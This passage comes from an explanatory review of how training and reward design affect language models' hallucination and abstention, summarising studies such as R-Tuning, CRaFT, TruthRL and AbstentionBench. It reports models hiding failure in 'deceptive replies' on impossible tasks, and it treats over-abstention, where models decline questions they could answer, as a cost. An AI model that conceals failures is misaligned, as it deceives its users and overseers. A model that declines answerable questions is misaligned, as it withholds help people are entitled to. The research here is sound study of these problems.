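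To test whether the problems used in training were responsible, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of them with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for refusing those. They kept everything else the same. The table shows each result after ordinary training and after training that included the unanswerable problems.

| Model | Refused, unanswerable word problems | Refused, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, school mathematics | Accuracy, 2023 competition |
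|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

Since both versions used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, the loss of refusals in the first version came from a reward that never credited them. The small change in the mixture had a very large effect in three of the four models. The smallest model learned to refuse only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training.

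The loss of accuracy is harder to judge because the biggest drops are on the 2023 competition, which has only 40 questions. The largest drop, 10 points, is in the model that barely learned to refuse. Over-abstention can hardly explain it, so some of the differences on this test are probably noise. The loss is clearer with a larger share of unanswerable problems. When half of the problems were unanswerable, average accuracy on answerable mathematics fell from about 55% to 45% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% in the Llama model.

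Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, because training on mathematics alone also made them refuse unanswerable factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?". The 94% and 99% in the table are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because all five tests of answerable questions were mathematical. A model that had learned to refuse nearly every factual question would produce the same figures. Ruling this out would have required testing the models on ordinary factual questions with known answers and counting how many they declined.

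The training data also has a flaw. o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions, and two of the researchers found that about 13% of a sample were faulty, for example because the problem could still be solved. A model trained on those would sometimes earn a reward for refusing a problem it could have solved.

### Reasoning models on unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a much wider range of questions. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others leave out essential information. For example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. A reply counts as an abstention if it avoids a definite answer, so pointing out the missing weight is enough. The main score is recall,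 the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained.

One study compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning models were a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1, and s1.1, which is based on Qwen 2.5 32B. They abstained 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even on mathematics and science questions, where their training had made them more accurate. When a problem lacked necessary information, they often made it up and then solved the problem with it.

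The developers of both models in this comparison trained them by supervised learning on chains of thought written by other reasoning models. Neither model went through reinforcement learning for reasoning, though the comparison is often cited as evidence about reinforcement learning. The result shows that a model can pick up the habit by imitation, but not how the habit arose in the models it imitated.

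The more direct evidence in *AbstentionBench* comes from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Abstention improved on most kinds of question while the model learned from example replies and then from pairs of better and worse replies. It got worse in the final stage, when the developers used reinforcement learning to reward verifiably correct answers to mathematics problems and correctly followed instructions. But for questions with missing context, abstention dropped most in the first stage, and Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the example replies covered few such questions. Reinforcement learning was one cause of the decline in abstention in Tülu 3, but probably not the only one.

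They also varied how long a model could reason. They cut off s1.1's chain of thought after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, then made it answer. Accuracy rose with more reasoning, while abstention stayed level on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. The distilled Llama model behaved the same way. Raising o1's reasoning effort setting had mixed effects.

The chains of thought often contained doubts that the final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that large reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. If so, part of the problem is that the models don't act on their doubts, which training could change. Counting doubts in the chain of thought as abstentions would not be a good fix, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that it also flagged more questions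 the models should have answered. s1.1 in particular had learned to write "Wait" and criticise itself whether or not anything was wrong.

It is uncertain how far these experiments explain o3's hallucinations. They mostly use unanswerable questions, whereas PersonQA questions presumably all have answers, which the model may not know. A model could be good at noticing that a question leaves out a dog's weight, which takes careful reading, but bad at noticing that it doesn't remember where a politician went to school, or the reverse. The experiments show that rewarding only right answers makes models abstain less. This supports the reward explanation for o3 but doesn't test it on the kind of question where o3 did badly.

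### Where reasoning helps

Reasoning can also make a model more factual. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models often had to reason before they could recall a fact across differently worded questions. The SimpleQA results in the GPT-5 card fit this finding. o3 attempted every question and still made fewer errors than GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering. o3 got 54% right and 46% wrong, while GPT-4o got 44% right and 52% wrong.

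In long answers the order was reversed. OpenAI asked its models for detailed replies on specific people, places and other subjects, then used o3 with a web browser to list and check the claims in each reply. When the models answered without web access, 7.9% of o3's claims about specific people, places and objects were wrong, against 1.1% for GPT-4o, according to a *Nature* article excerpted in HumanProgress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*. OpenAI put o3's error rate at 24.2% for biographies of notable people. If o3 graded its own claims more leniently than GPT-4o's, the real gap is larger.

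o3 did better than GPT-4o on SimpleQA but much worse on biographies. One possible reason is that a short question asks for a single fact, which a chain of thought may help to retrieve, while in a long reply the model chooses how many details to include. A model that tends to make more claims will add some that it is less sure of. OpenAI hasn't tested this explanation.

A model can also give a wrong answer when it knows the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. The model had to pick the right name without tools. Across 2,925 questions and eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%. Many of the errors occurred even when the model could correctly answer separate questions about the relevant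 facts.

They explain this with a two-step model of inference. The language model first goes from the prompt to a "key", such as one of the two scientists, and then from the key to a task or association. If one scientist appears much more often in the training data, the language model can follow that path even though the prompt rules it out. Their theorem assumes that, once the two candidates are fixed, the rest of the prompt doesn't change which one the language model favours. This comes close to assuming the failure they want to explain, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

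Another 500 questions tested everyday choices in which the tempting option wouldn't work, such as walking when the person needs a vehicle at their destination. The Gemini model made 18 mistakes, the GPT model 44, the Claude model 81 and the DeepSeek model 182. The questions forced a choice, so the models could not have avoided these errors by abstaining.

### GPT-5 and later releases

GPT-5, released in August 2025, came as a reasoning model, called gpt-5-thinking in the card, and a faster model called gpt-5-main. The table below compares their SimpleQA results with those of the models they replaced. The last two columns are calculated.

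| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 55% | 40% | 5% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 46% |
| GPT-5, fast | 46% | 47% | 7% | 49% |

On these questions the reasoning model improved only slightly. Its error rate fell by 6 points and its answer rate by 5. The small reasoning model changed far more, mainly by abstaining, as the earlier comparison of GPT-5-mini with o4-mini showed. GPT-5's smallest reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, also left 58% of the questions unanswered, but it was right on only 26% of those it attempted.

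The improvement was much larger on longer replies. On prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on, OpenAI found that the share of factual claims with errors was 65% lower for GPT-5's reasoning model than for o3. iThinkDifferent's *ChatGPT-5 shows fewer hallucinations but still makes mistakes* gives the rates as 4.5% and 12.7%, with GPT-4o at 12.9%. The share of replies with at least one major error was 78% lower, which matches the 4.8% and 22% in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here*. So o3 was about as error-prone as GPT-4o on everyday questions with web access, despite its poor record on PersonQA.

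These rates are percentages of claims or replies, so they don't show how often a model declined to answer. A model could lower them by knowing more, by checking more on the web or by leaving out doubtful details. Without browsing, 3.7% of the claims in GPT-5's biographies were wrong, against 24.2% for o3, so better searching can't fully explain the improvement. But GPT-5 still got 39% of citations wrong offline, about half as many as GPT-4o, according to Asai, a researcher quoted in the *Nature* article.

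OpenAI also tried to train GPT-5's reasoning model not to hide failure. It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, such as coding without the necessary network access, browsing with broken tools, or answering a question about a missing image, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. The results for o3 and GPT-5 were as follows.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
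| Deceptive replies, coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive replies, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive replies, missing image | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench recall | 44% | 53% |

The first three tests closely resemble the situations that OpenAI trained on, and the improvement on them is dramatic. AbstentionBench covers many kinds of unanswerable question, and GPT-5 still failed to abstain on nearly half of those that called for it. The training seems to have fixed mostly the failures that it covered. Even so, it shows that a reasoning model can become much more candid about what it can't do if training rewards candour.

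Progress after GPT-5 was uneven. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%, New Data Shows*, citing the GPT-5.2 system card, reports that the share of claims with errors was 1.1% for GPT-5, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 0.8% for GPT-5.2. The share of replies with a major error was 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%. Because GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5, the improvement in GPT-5.2 looks larger when measured against GPT-5.1. Compared with GPT-5, GPT-5.2 had about 27% fewer wrong claims and 21% fewer replies with a major error.

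The figures for GPT-5 also show why error rates are only safe to compare within the same system card. Its rate of wrong claims fell from 4.5% in August to 1.1% in these later results, while its rate of replies with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. This was nominally the same model, so OpenAI probably changed the test or the grader.

AA-Omniscience, an outside test, allows a comparison over a longer period on the same questions. On its original version, GPT-5.5 gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than GPT-5, while the share of questions partly correct or unanswered fell from 12% to 6%. GPT-5.5 therefore made fewer errors because it knew more, not because it was more willing to abstain. OpenAI reduced errors in its small models the opposite way, by having them abstain more.

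Training a model to reason doesn't determine its answer rate, and other developers have made different choices from OpenAI's. In the SimpleQA experiment described earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained far more often than GPT-5, Grok 4 or Gemini 3 Pro when given no scoring rule, though all four are reasoning models. If OpenAI had published a net score for PersonQA in April 2025, as Anthropic later did for other tests in its Claude Opus 4.6 card, readers would have seen o3's 26 beside o1's 31 without having to work out the unanswered questions themselves.

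## Teaching a model to say it does not know from examples

A developer can teach a model to abstain without rewards by using supervised fine-tuning. The developer continues training an existing model on a modest set of questions paired with replies, some of which are "I don't know", and the model learns to imitate those replies. Choosing which questions should get "I don't know" is hard because the right choice depends on what that particular model knows.

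The developer gives the model a large set of questions with known answers and checks its replies. The developer keeps the known answers to the questions the model gets right and replaces the rest with "I don't know". The developer then fine-tunes the model on the mixture, hoping that it will also abstain on new questions it would get wrong.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) gave the method the name that many later papers use. Its main version was milder than the one above. It kept the correct answer in every example and added "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. The paper replaced the answer only in a variant, but later work such as *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses the name for training on examples in which the model declines to answer.

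After the training, LLaMA-7B declined 97% of questions with false premises, up from 9% before it and compared with 18% after ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. All the questions in that set were unanswerable, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. On ordinary questions, Zhang, Diao and colleagues reported accuracy only on the questions the model answered, which leaves out any right answers it lost by declining. They also measured how well the model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, and the training did better than ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons.

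### Training on facts the model does not know

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to guess. He described a pretrained model as storing facts, some more firmly than others, and fine-tuning as teaching it to use them in replies. If an example gives an answer the model doesn't know, the model learns to produce something that sounds right whether or not it has the fact. An example that says "I don't know" when the model does know the answer teaches it to withhold answers. People who write example replies can't see what the model knows, so they are bound to make both mistakes. Training a small model to imitate a larger, more knowledgeable one has the same problem.

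In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer questions from memory and varied the share of examples that contained facts new to the model. The models learned these examples more slowly than ones that matched what they already knew. As they did learn them, their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly. Since the harm comes late in training, stopping early should avoid much of it.

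*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two findings. First, fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions the way the unfamiliar examples in their fine-tuning data were answered. This is a good reason to expect relabelling to work, because if those examples are labelled "I don't know", the model should give that answer to other unfamiliar questions. Second, a newly learned answer becomes more probable even in unrelated contexts. For instance, a model that has just learned that an obscure person came from Leeds might become more likely to answer "Leeds" to questions about other people.

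Fine-tuning on unknown facts is probably not the main source of hallucination, though, since models already guess after pretraining. The three models that Zhang, Diao and colleagues tested declined 2% to 28% of unanswerable questions before any fine-tuning, even though the prompt allowed them to decline.

### The cost in right answers

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, measured how many known answers a model loses through this training. They asked Llama-2-7B-chat each TriviaQA question ten times and counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right. Of the 11,313 test questions, 45% counted as known. The table shows the results after fine-tuning, as percentages of all questions.

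| Model, and whose errors set the labels | Right | Wrong | Declined, not counted as known | Declined, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, its own | 28.6 | 6.0 | 46.2 | 19.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B's | 18.4 | 3.3 | 50.7 | 27.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, Baichuan2-7B's | 8.9 | 1.7 | 53.1 | 36.4 |
| Llama-2-70B, its own | 57.8 | 8.7 | 22.7 | 10.8 |

In the first row, the model was right on 83% of the questions it attempted, but it declined 43% of those it had known (19.2 out of 45).

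Even a 16-point drop understates the loss, because a question that the model gets right nine times in ten doesn't count as known, so declining it counts as a correct abstention. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that the same model gets 54% of TriviaQA questions right in one ordinary attempt. By that measure, right answers fell by about 25 points, although the two papers may have used different prompts.

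The second and third rows, which test the other half of Schulman's argument, show that labels have to come from the model that will be trained on them. Labels in those rows came from models with different knowledge, so more of them trained Llama to decline questions it could answer, and correct answers fell to 18% and 9%.

Cheng and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. For a known question, "I don't know" was the rejected reply. Right answers rose from 28.6% to 39.3%, while correct abstentions fell from 46.2% to 38.6%. This was a better tradeoff than training on plain examples, since the extra answers were mostly right.

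### Why trained models decline questions they could answer

One cause is the cut-off that sets the labels. If a model gets a question right 95% of the time, the chance that ten answers are all right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the ten-out-of-ten rule relabels about 40% of such questions "I don't know". The rule is equally likely to keep or replace the answer when the model has a 93% chance of being right, which corresponds to an error penalty L of about 14. For *R-Tuning*'s rule, which uses a single answer, that point is 50%, or L = 1. This rule is also much noisier, since a question that the model gets right 80% of the time has a 20% chance of the wrong label. A developer who picks a cut-off is therefore also choosing L, perhaps without realising it.

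Similar questions can also get opposite labels. A model may name the right river for Vienna but the wrong one for Graz, even though it represents the two questions almost identically. If it can't distinguish them, it will learn to decline both or answer both. Zhu and colleagues found many such pairs in a model's internal representations and call this static conflict. They say it arises because a small change in the representation can flip the most likely answer from right to wrong. The model's certainty changes more smoothly, so they suggest using it alongside correctness to choose the examples.

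A model's knowledge also shifts during training, so a label that was correct at the start can become wrong. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered well. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the probability of the right option rose for 69% of the questions where it had been below one half, though some of these rises may have been tiny. On TriviaQA, where they counted right answers out of ten, between 12% and 23% of such questions improved. The effect therefore looks real but smaller for open questions than the MMLU figure suggests.

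The share of abstentions in the examples also matters. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used *R-Tuning*'s labels to prepare small models for reinforcement learning, and after this supervised step about 60% of replies were "I don't know". IBM's 2-billion-parameter Granite model originally got 49.6% of mathematics problems right. After both steps, it got 21.3% right and left 44.4% unanswered. Another version, trained instead on examples in which a random 30% of answers were "I don't know", got 35% right and made fewer errors, 26% against 33.7%. Random labels contain no information about what the model knows, so the number of abstentions seems to have mattered more than which questions had them. This is weak evidence, because the test had only about 100 questions and the version with *R-Tuning*'s labels got more medical multiple-choice questions right,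 47% against 39%.

### Attempts to correct the method

Zhu and colleagues proposed CRaFT to address both conflicts. It drops questions that the model got wrong but is getting better at. Of the rest, it keeps the answers to those the model gets right with the most certainty, and relabels those it gets wrong with the least certainty as "I don't know". As a result, questions that the model gets wrong with high certainty, which lead to the most misleading hallucinations, are the least likely to appear as examples of when to abstain.

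The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct as right and wrong answers per hundred questions. "Simple relabelling" is the basic procedure from the start of this section. They trained one version of the model on MMLU questions and another on TriviaQA. They used the TriviaQA version to answer Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches it had not been trained on.

| Questions | Untrained | Told to abstain if unsure | Simple relabelling | CRaFT |
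|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.8 right, 33.1 wrong | 50.0, 17.0 | 63.9, 21.6 | 53.3, 9.6 |
| TriviaQA | 66.8 right, 33.2 wrong | 53.9, 20.8 | 45.4, 13.2 | 43.5, 10.9 |
| Natural Questions | 40.3 right, 59.7 wrong | 31.1, 38.6 | 17.2, 25.6 | 19.0, 27.5 |

On TriviaQA, all three methods lost a little more than one right answer for each error they removed. Withholding answers at random would have lost two per error, so the methods were better than chance at withholding wrong answers. But at L = 1, the untrained model scores higher than all three trained ones. Simple relabelling did much better on MMLU, where it lost 0.25 right answers per error removed. It also did better on TriviaQA with the weaker Llama-2-7B, at about 0.46, partly because that model had more errors to remove.

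CRaFT leaves the model with fewer right answers than simple relabelling on both MMLU and TriviaQA, although its purpose was to reduce over-abstention. Zhu and colleagues judge it better by a score of their own, the Truthful Helpfulness Score, which they define through the area of a triangle. The formula reduces to

right answers − L × wrong answers

where L is the untrained model's right answers divided by its wrong ones. It is thus an ordinary error penalty, set so that the untrained model always scores zero. For Llama-3 on TriviaQA, L is about 2, and CRaFT wins by 21.5 to 18.8. The two methods tie at about 0.8, so CRaFT is the better choice only for someone who cares about errors at least that much. The definition also makes the penalty harsher for a better model, which has no obvious justification.

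The results on Natural Questions are the most discouraging. The untrained model was right on 40% of the questions it attempted. After simple relabelling, the model attempted fewer than half of those questions and was still right on only 40% of the ones it attempted. The untrained model would have been just as accurate if it had declined questions at random.

Over-abstention does not explain all of that loss. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on TriviaQA answers without relabelling any of them. Its right answers fell from 40.3% to 21.0% on Natural Questions and from 66.8% to 55.0% on TriviaQA, where errors rose from 33.2% to 38.1%. This is what one would expect from Schulman's argument, since many of the answers must have been new to the model. However, three passes of training on short trivia answers could also have damaged the model more generally.

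A later paper, *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), instead builds the examples from the model's internal beliefs, to avoid both over-abstention and guessing. Other developers have switched to training with rewards, or leave the model unchanged and train a separate component to filter its answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) found that such a filter worked well on TriviaQA, but on Natural Questions it scored below a system that never answers.

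### Telling the model to abstain

Instructing a model to say it doesn't know takes far less work than training it to. Cheng and colleagues told Llama-2-7B-chat to reply only "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. With this instruction, it answered 37.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly and correctly declined 29.6%, compared with 28.6% and 46.2% after fine-tuning on examples. In Zhu's results, the instruction lost about as many right answers per error avoided as training did on TriviaQA, and fewer on Natural Questions (0.44, against 0.68 for simple relabelling).

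Results can look much better with stronger models and easier tests. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave three OpenAI models 50 questions, most with a passage of text. Only ten were answerable. For the others, the passage was missing, lacked the answer or contradicted itself, or the prompt demanded a confident but unsupported answer. The hallucination rate was the share of all 50 questions that a model answered when it should have abstained. An instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient lowered this rate from 38% to 0% for GPT-4o-mini, from 30% to 0% for GPT-4o and from 50% to 6% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

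When given the instruction, both GPT-4o models declined one of the ten answerable questions, so the true rate for each could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to above 40%. The answerable questions came with text containing the answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model can judge its own memory.

A second experiment suggests that the instruction can make models abstain far too often in everyday use. Hintsanen asked 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and left the space for evidence empty. The two GPT-4o models declined all 100, and GPT-3.5-turbo declined 62. Hintsanen counts every abstention as correct because no evidence was available. But GPT-4o could surely have answered many of these questions from memory, and users of an ordinary chatbot would want it to. The instruction suits a system that should answer only from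 supplied documents. Moon's experiments showed that small changes in the instruction's wording can also change the abstention rate a great deal.

### What to check before release

Before training, a developer should set aside questions that the original model answers correctly, and afterwards count how many it still gets right, how many it declines and how many it gets wrong. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) makes keeping these right answers an explicit goal. Declined questions show over-abstention, while new errors show that the training has damaged what the model knew. The count should include questions that the model used to get right seven or eight times in ten, since a strict cut-off would leave them out. Some of the questions should come from a source that the training didn't use, because Llama-3's abstentions looked reasonable on TriviaQA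 and useless on Natural Questions. Dividing the right answers lost by the errors removed gives a ratio to compare with L and with the same ratio for a plain instruction.

Unknowable questions, such as those about invented things or events after the model's training ended, test whether it abstains when it can't have the answer. This test is easy to pass. Llama-2-7B-chat declined 92% of questions about made-up entities when given only the instruction, and 98% after fine-tuning. A fair test therefore also includes answerable questions with the same style and subject.

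*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) used the same process to generate 700 answerable questions about the video game *Minecraft* and 300 about features too new to appear in the documents available to the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash saw five retrieved passages with each question. It correctly abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions with reasoning off and 73.7% with reasoning on, but its accuracy on the answerable questions was 56.8% with reasoning off and 69.7% with reasoning on. A test with only unanswerable questions would have missed this difference in accuracy. Ten models also abstained less when a question came with a short story about a player's situation (51% on average, against 57% for the bare question), so testing with bare questions can overestimate how often a model abstains.

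The grader also has to distinguish "I don't know" from a false denial. The game added copper horse armour after the documents were written. When asked about it, one model replied that no such item existed and gave its protection as zero. Thakur and colleagues count this as a failure because the model had no grounds for the claim. A grader looking only for refusals could count the reply as an abstention.

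The developer should also test the model's helpfulness on ordinary tasks, such as writing, coding and following instructions, before and after the training. The main results of Zhang, Diao and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues all come from question answering, so they don't show whether the training also makes models decline other kinds of requests. IFEval and WildBench, described earlier, would cover some of these tasks. The tests should include requests with several parts, because a model that has learned one fixed refusal from short trivia questions may decline to write a whole biography when it is unsure only of the birthday.

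## Rewarding abstention in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, developers set rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, then score the replies the model currently gives. When they instead train a model on example replies, they decide in advance which questions it should decline, and those labels go out of date as its knowledge changes.

If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right earns a higher average reward than abstaining. o3 may have learned to guess this way. A three-valued reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. The table gives the average reward for a guess under each scheme, and abstaining earns 0 under all of them.

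| Chance of being right | No penalty | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −0.9 | −2.8 | −8.5 |
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 | −7 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The columns with a penalty turn positive at the thresholds given by Chow's rule, 50%, 75% and 90%. Some developers instead fix the reward for a wrong answer at −1 and vary the reward for abstaining, r. This is the same rule on a different scale, with a threshold of (1 + r)/2 and an equivalent penalty of L = (1 + r)/(1 − r). An r of 0.5 corresponds to L = 3, and an r of −0.5 to L = 1/3.

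Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several replies to the same question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes replies with positive results more likely. Suppose eight replies include one right answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions. With no penalty for wrong answers, the average reward is 0.125, and the wrong answers and abstentions are equally far below it, so training treats them alike. With a penalty of L = 1, the average is −0.375. The abstentions are now above average and the wrong answers below it, so the model learns to abstain on this question, which is appropriate because only one of its five answers was correct.

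### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with L = 1 on CRAG, a set of factual questions. For comparison, they used the same method with a two-valued reward, which gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else. The table shows Llama's results on CRAG test questions, with and without retrieved documents. The unanswered share is 100% minus the shares of right and wrong answers.

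| Version | Right, with documents | Wrong | Unanswered | Right, from memory | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Trained on relabelled examples | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

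The two-valued reward produced the most right answers and almost eliminated abstention. Per hundred questions, TruthRL gave about four fewer right answers than the two-valued reward, but also 20 fewer wrong answers with documents and 41 fewer without. TruthRL is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

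The behaviour also carried over to questions from other sources. When Llama answered Natural Questions from memory, it got 43.8% right and 30.9% wrong after training, compared with 43.9% and 49.2% before. Training on relabelled examples had not made a similar Llama model more accurate on the Natural Questions it attempted. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the TruthRL model declined to answer 2.7% and got 84.6% right, while the model trained on relabelled examples declined 91.3%. But neither model scored above zero at L = 1 on MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer, so each would have done better by never answering.

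Wei and colleagues also tried making the reward for abstention depend on the question. They sampled 256 answers to each training question from the original model and, if none was right, gave "I don't know" the full reward of 1. This lowered Llama's score on CRAG from 37 to 33 when the model was given documents. They think the labels for which questions the model couldn't answer went out of date during training.

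Zhang and colleagues, whose formula splits a method's gain into better answers and better abstentions, found that TruthRL's advantage over a filter came from better answers. They ran both methods on three models and three sets of factual questions. The filter withheld the original model's answers when its sampled replies disagreed in meaning, and they adjusted it to answer the same share of questions as TruthRL. The original model had got about 84% of the questions withheld by each method wrong, so TruthRL's abstentions were no better chosen than the filter's. TruthRL still made fewer errors because training had corrected some of its answers, a net gain of about five correct answers per hundred questions answered.

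### A separate model for each penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, first tested whether instructions alone could get models to abstain when they would otherwise be wrong. They gave 11 frontier models questions from GSM8K, medical exams and GPQA, and told them that they could abstain and would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and neither figure changed much as the penalty rose. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong scores −910, while one that never answers scores 0. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more at higher penalties, but on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall. Models may be better at detecting that they lack an obscure fact than at detecting a mistake in their own calculations.

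Reinforced Hesitation is a training method that uses the three-valued reward. The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B at each of six values of L, the penalty for a wrong answer, on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. With no penalty, the model got about 84% right and 16% wrong. With L = 1, it got 77.5% right and left 19.5% unanswered. With L = 10, it left about a third unanswered, and more than 99% of its answers were right. Most of the abstentions were on hard puzzles. With L = 20, the model stopped answering.

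They also trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. Some figures in the table are calculated from the published ones.

| Training penalty | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.2% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

Raising the penalty from zero to L = 1 removed about five errors for each right answer lost, which is a good trade. Raising it from L = 1 to L = 10 lost seven right answers for each error removed, which is worthwhile only if an error is at least seven times as bad as a lost right answer. No single model was best at every penalty, and the model trained at a given penalty wasn't always the best at that penalty. On MATH it was best at three of the five penalties.

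To avoid training a separate model for each penalty, Mohamadi and colleagues tried a single model that read the penalty in its prompt, with a random penalty for each training question. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 points over the whole range, against 34 for the separate models. A model trained only at the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better. They suspect that the changing penalties acted partly as noise in training. Terven and colleagues also put the threshold, t, in the prompt when they trained Qwen3-14B. A right answer earned 1 − t and a wrong one −t, so a guess with probability p of being right earned p − t on average. None of their changes to the reinforcement learning gave consistent gains, but each run had only 504 questions and 252 updates.

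### Passing abstentions to another model

When a model trained with a high penalty for wrong answers abstains, the question can go to a model trained with a lower one. Mohamadi and colleagues put each question to the model trained with a penalty of L = 10, then to those trained with L = 5, 2, 1 and 0 in turn, until one answered. On MATH, this got 90.0% of questions right with an average of 1.58 calls per question. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts by the L = 0 model got 91.1% right, but used about ten times as many calls.

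The full chain saves computation, but it still got 10.0% of questions wrong because its last model answers nearly all the questions that the four others declined. Stopping before that model gave 88.5% right, 6.9% wrong and 4.6% unanswered. The last step adds about 1.4 right answers and 3.1 errors per hundred questions, which is worthwhile only if L is below about 0.5.

Asking the same model again after it abstains also produces more correct answers, because the model may reason differently on another attempt. On the logic puzzles, allowing up to 64 attempts raised the L = 1 model's share of correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5% and cut its unanswered share from 19.5% to 0.5%. Its share of wrong answers rose from about 3% to about 7%. Each extra attempt gives the model another chance to answer a question it is unsure about, so allowing many retries in effect lowers the threshold for answering.

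### Small changes in the reward for abstaining

In January 2026, Jha and colleagues varied r on medical multiple-choice questions, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. They trained the small Granite model described earlier and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3. Each cell gives the percentages of questions answered right, answered wrong and left unanswered.

| r | Equivalent threshold | Granite | Qwen |
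|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49, 51, 0 | 61, 39, 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46, 46, 7 | 60, 33, 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15, 6, 78 | 56, 27, 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0, 0, 100 | 48, 10, 41 |

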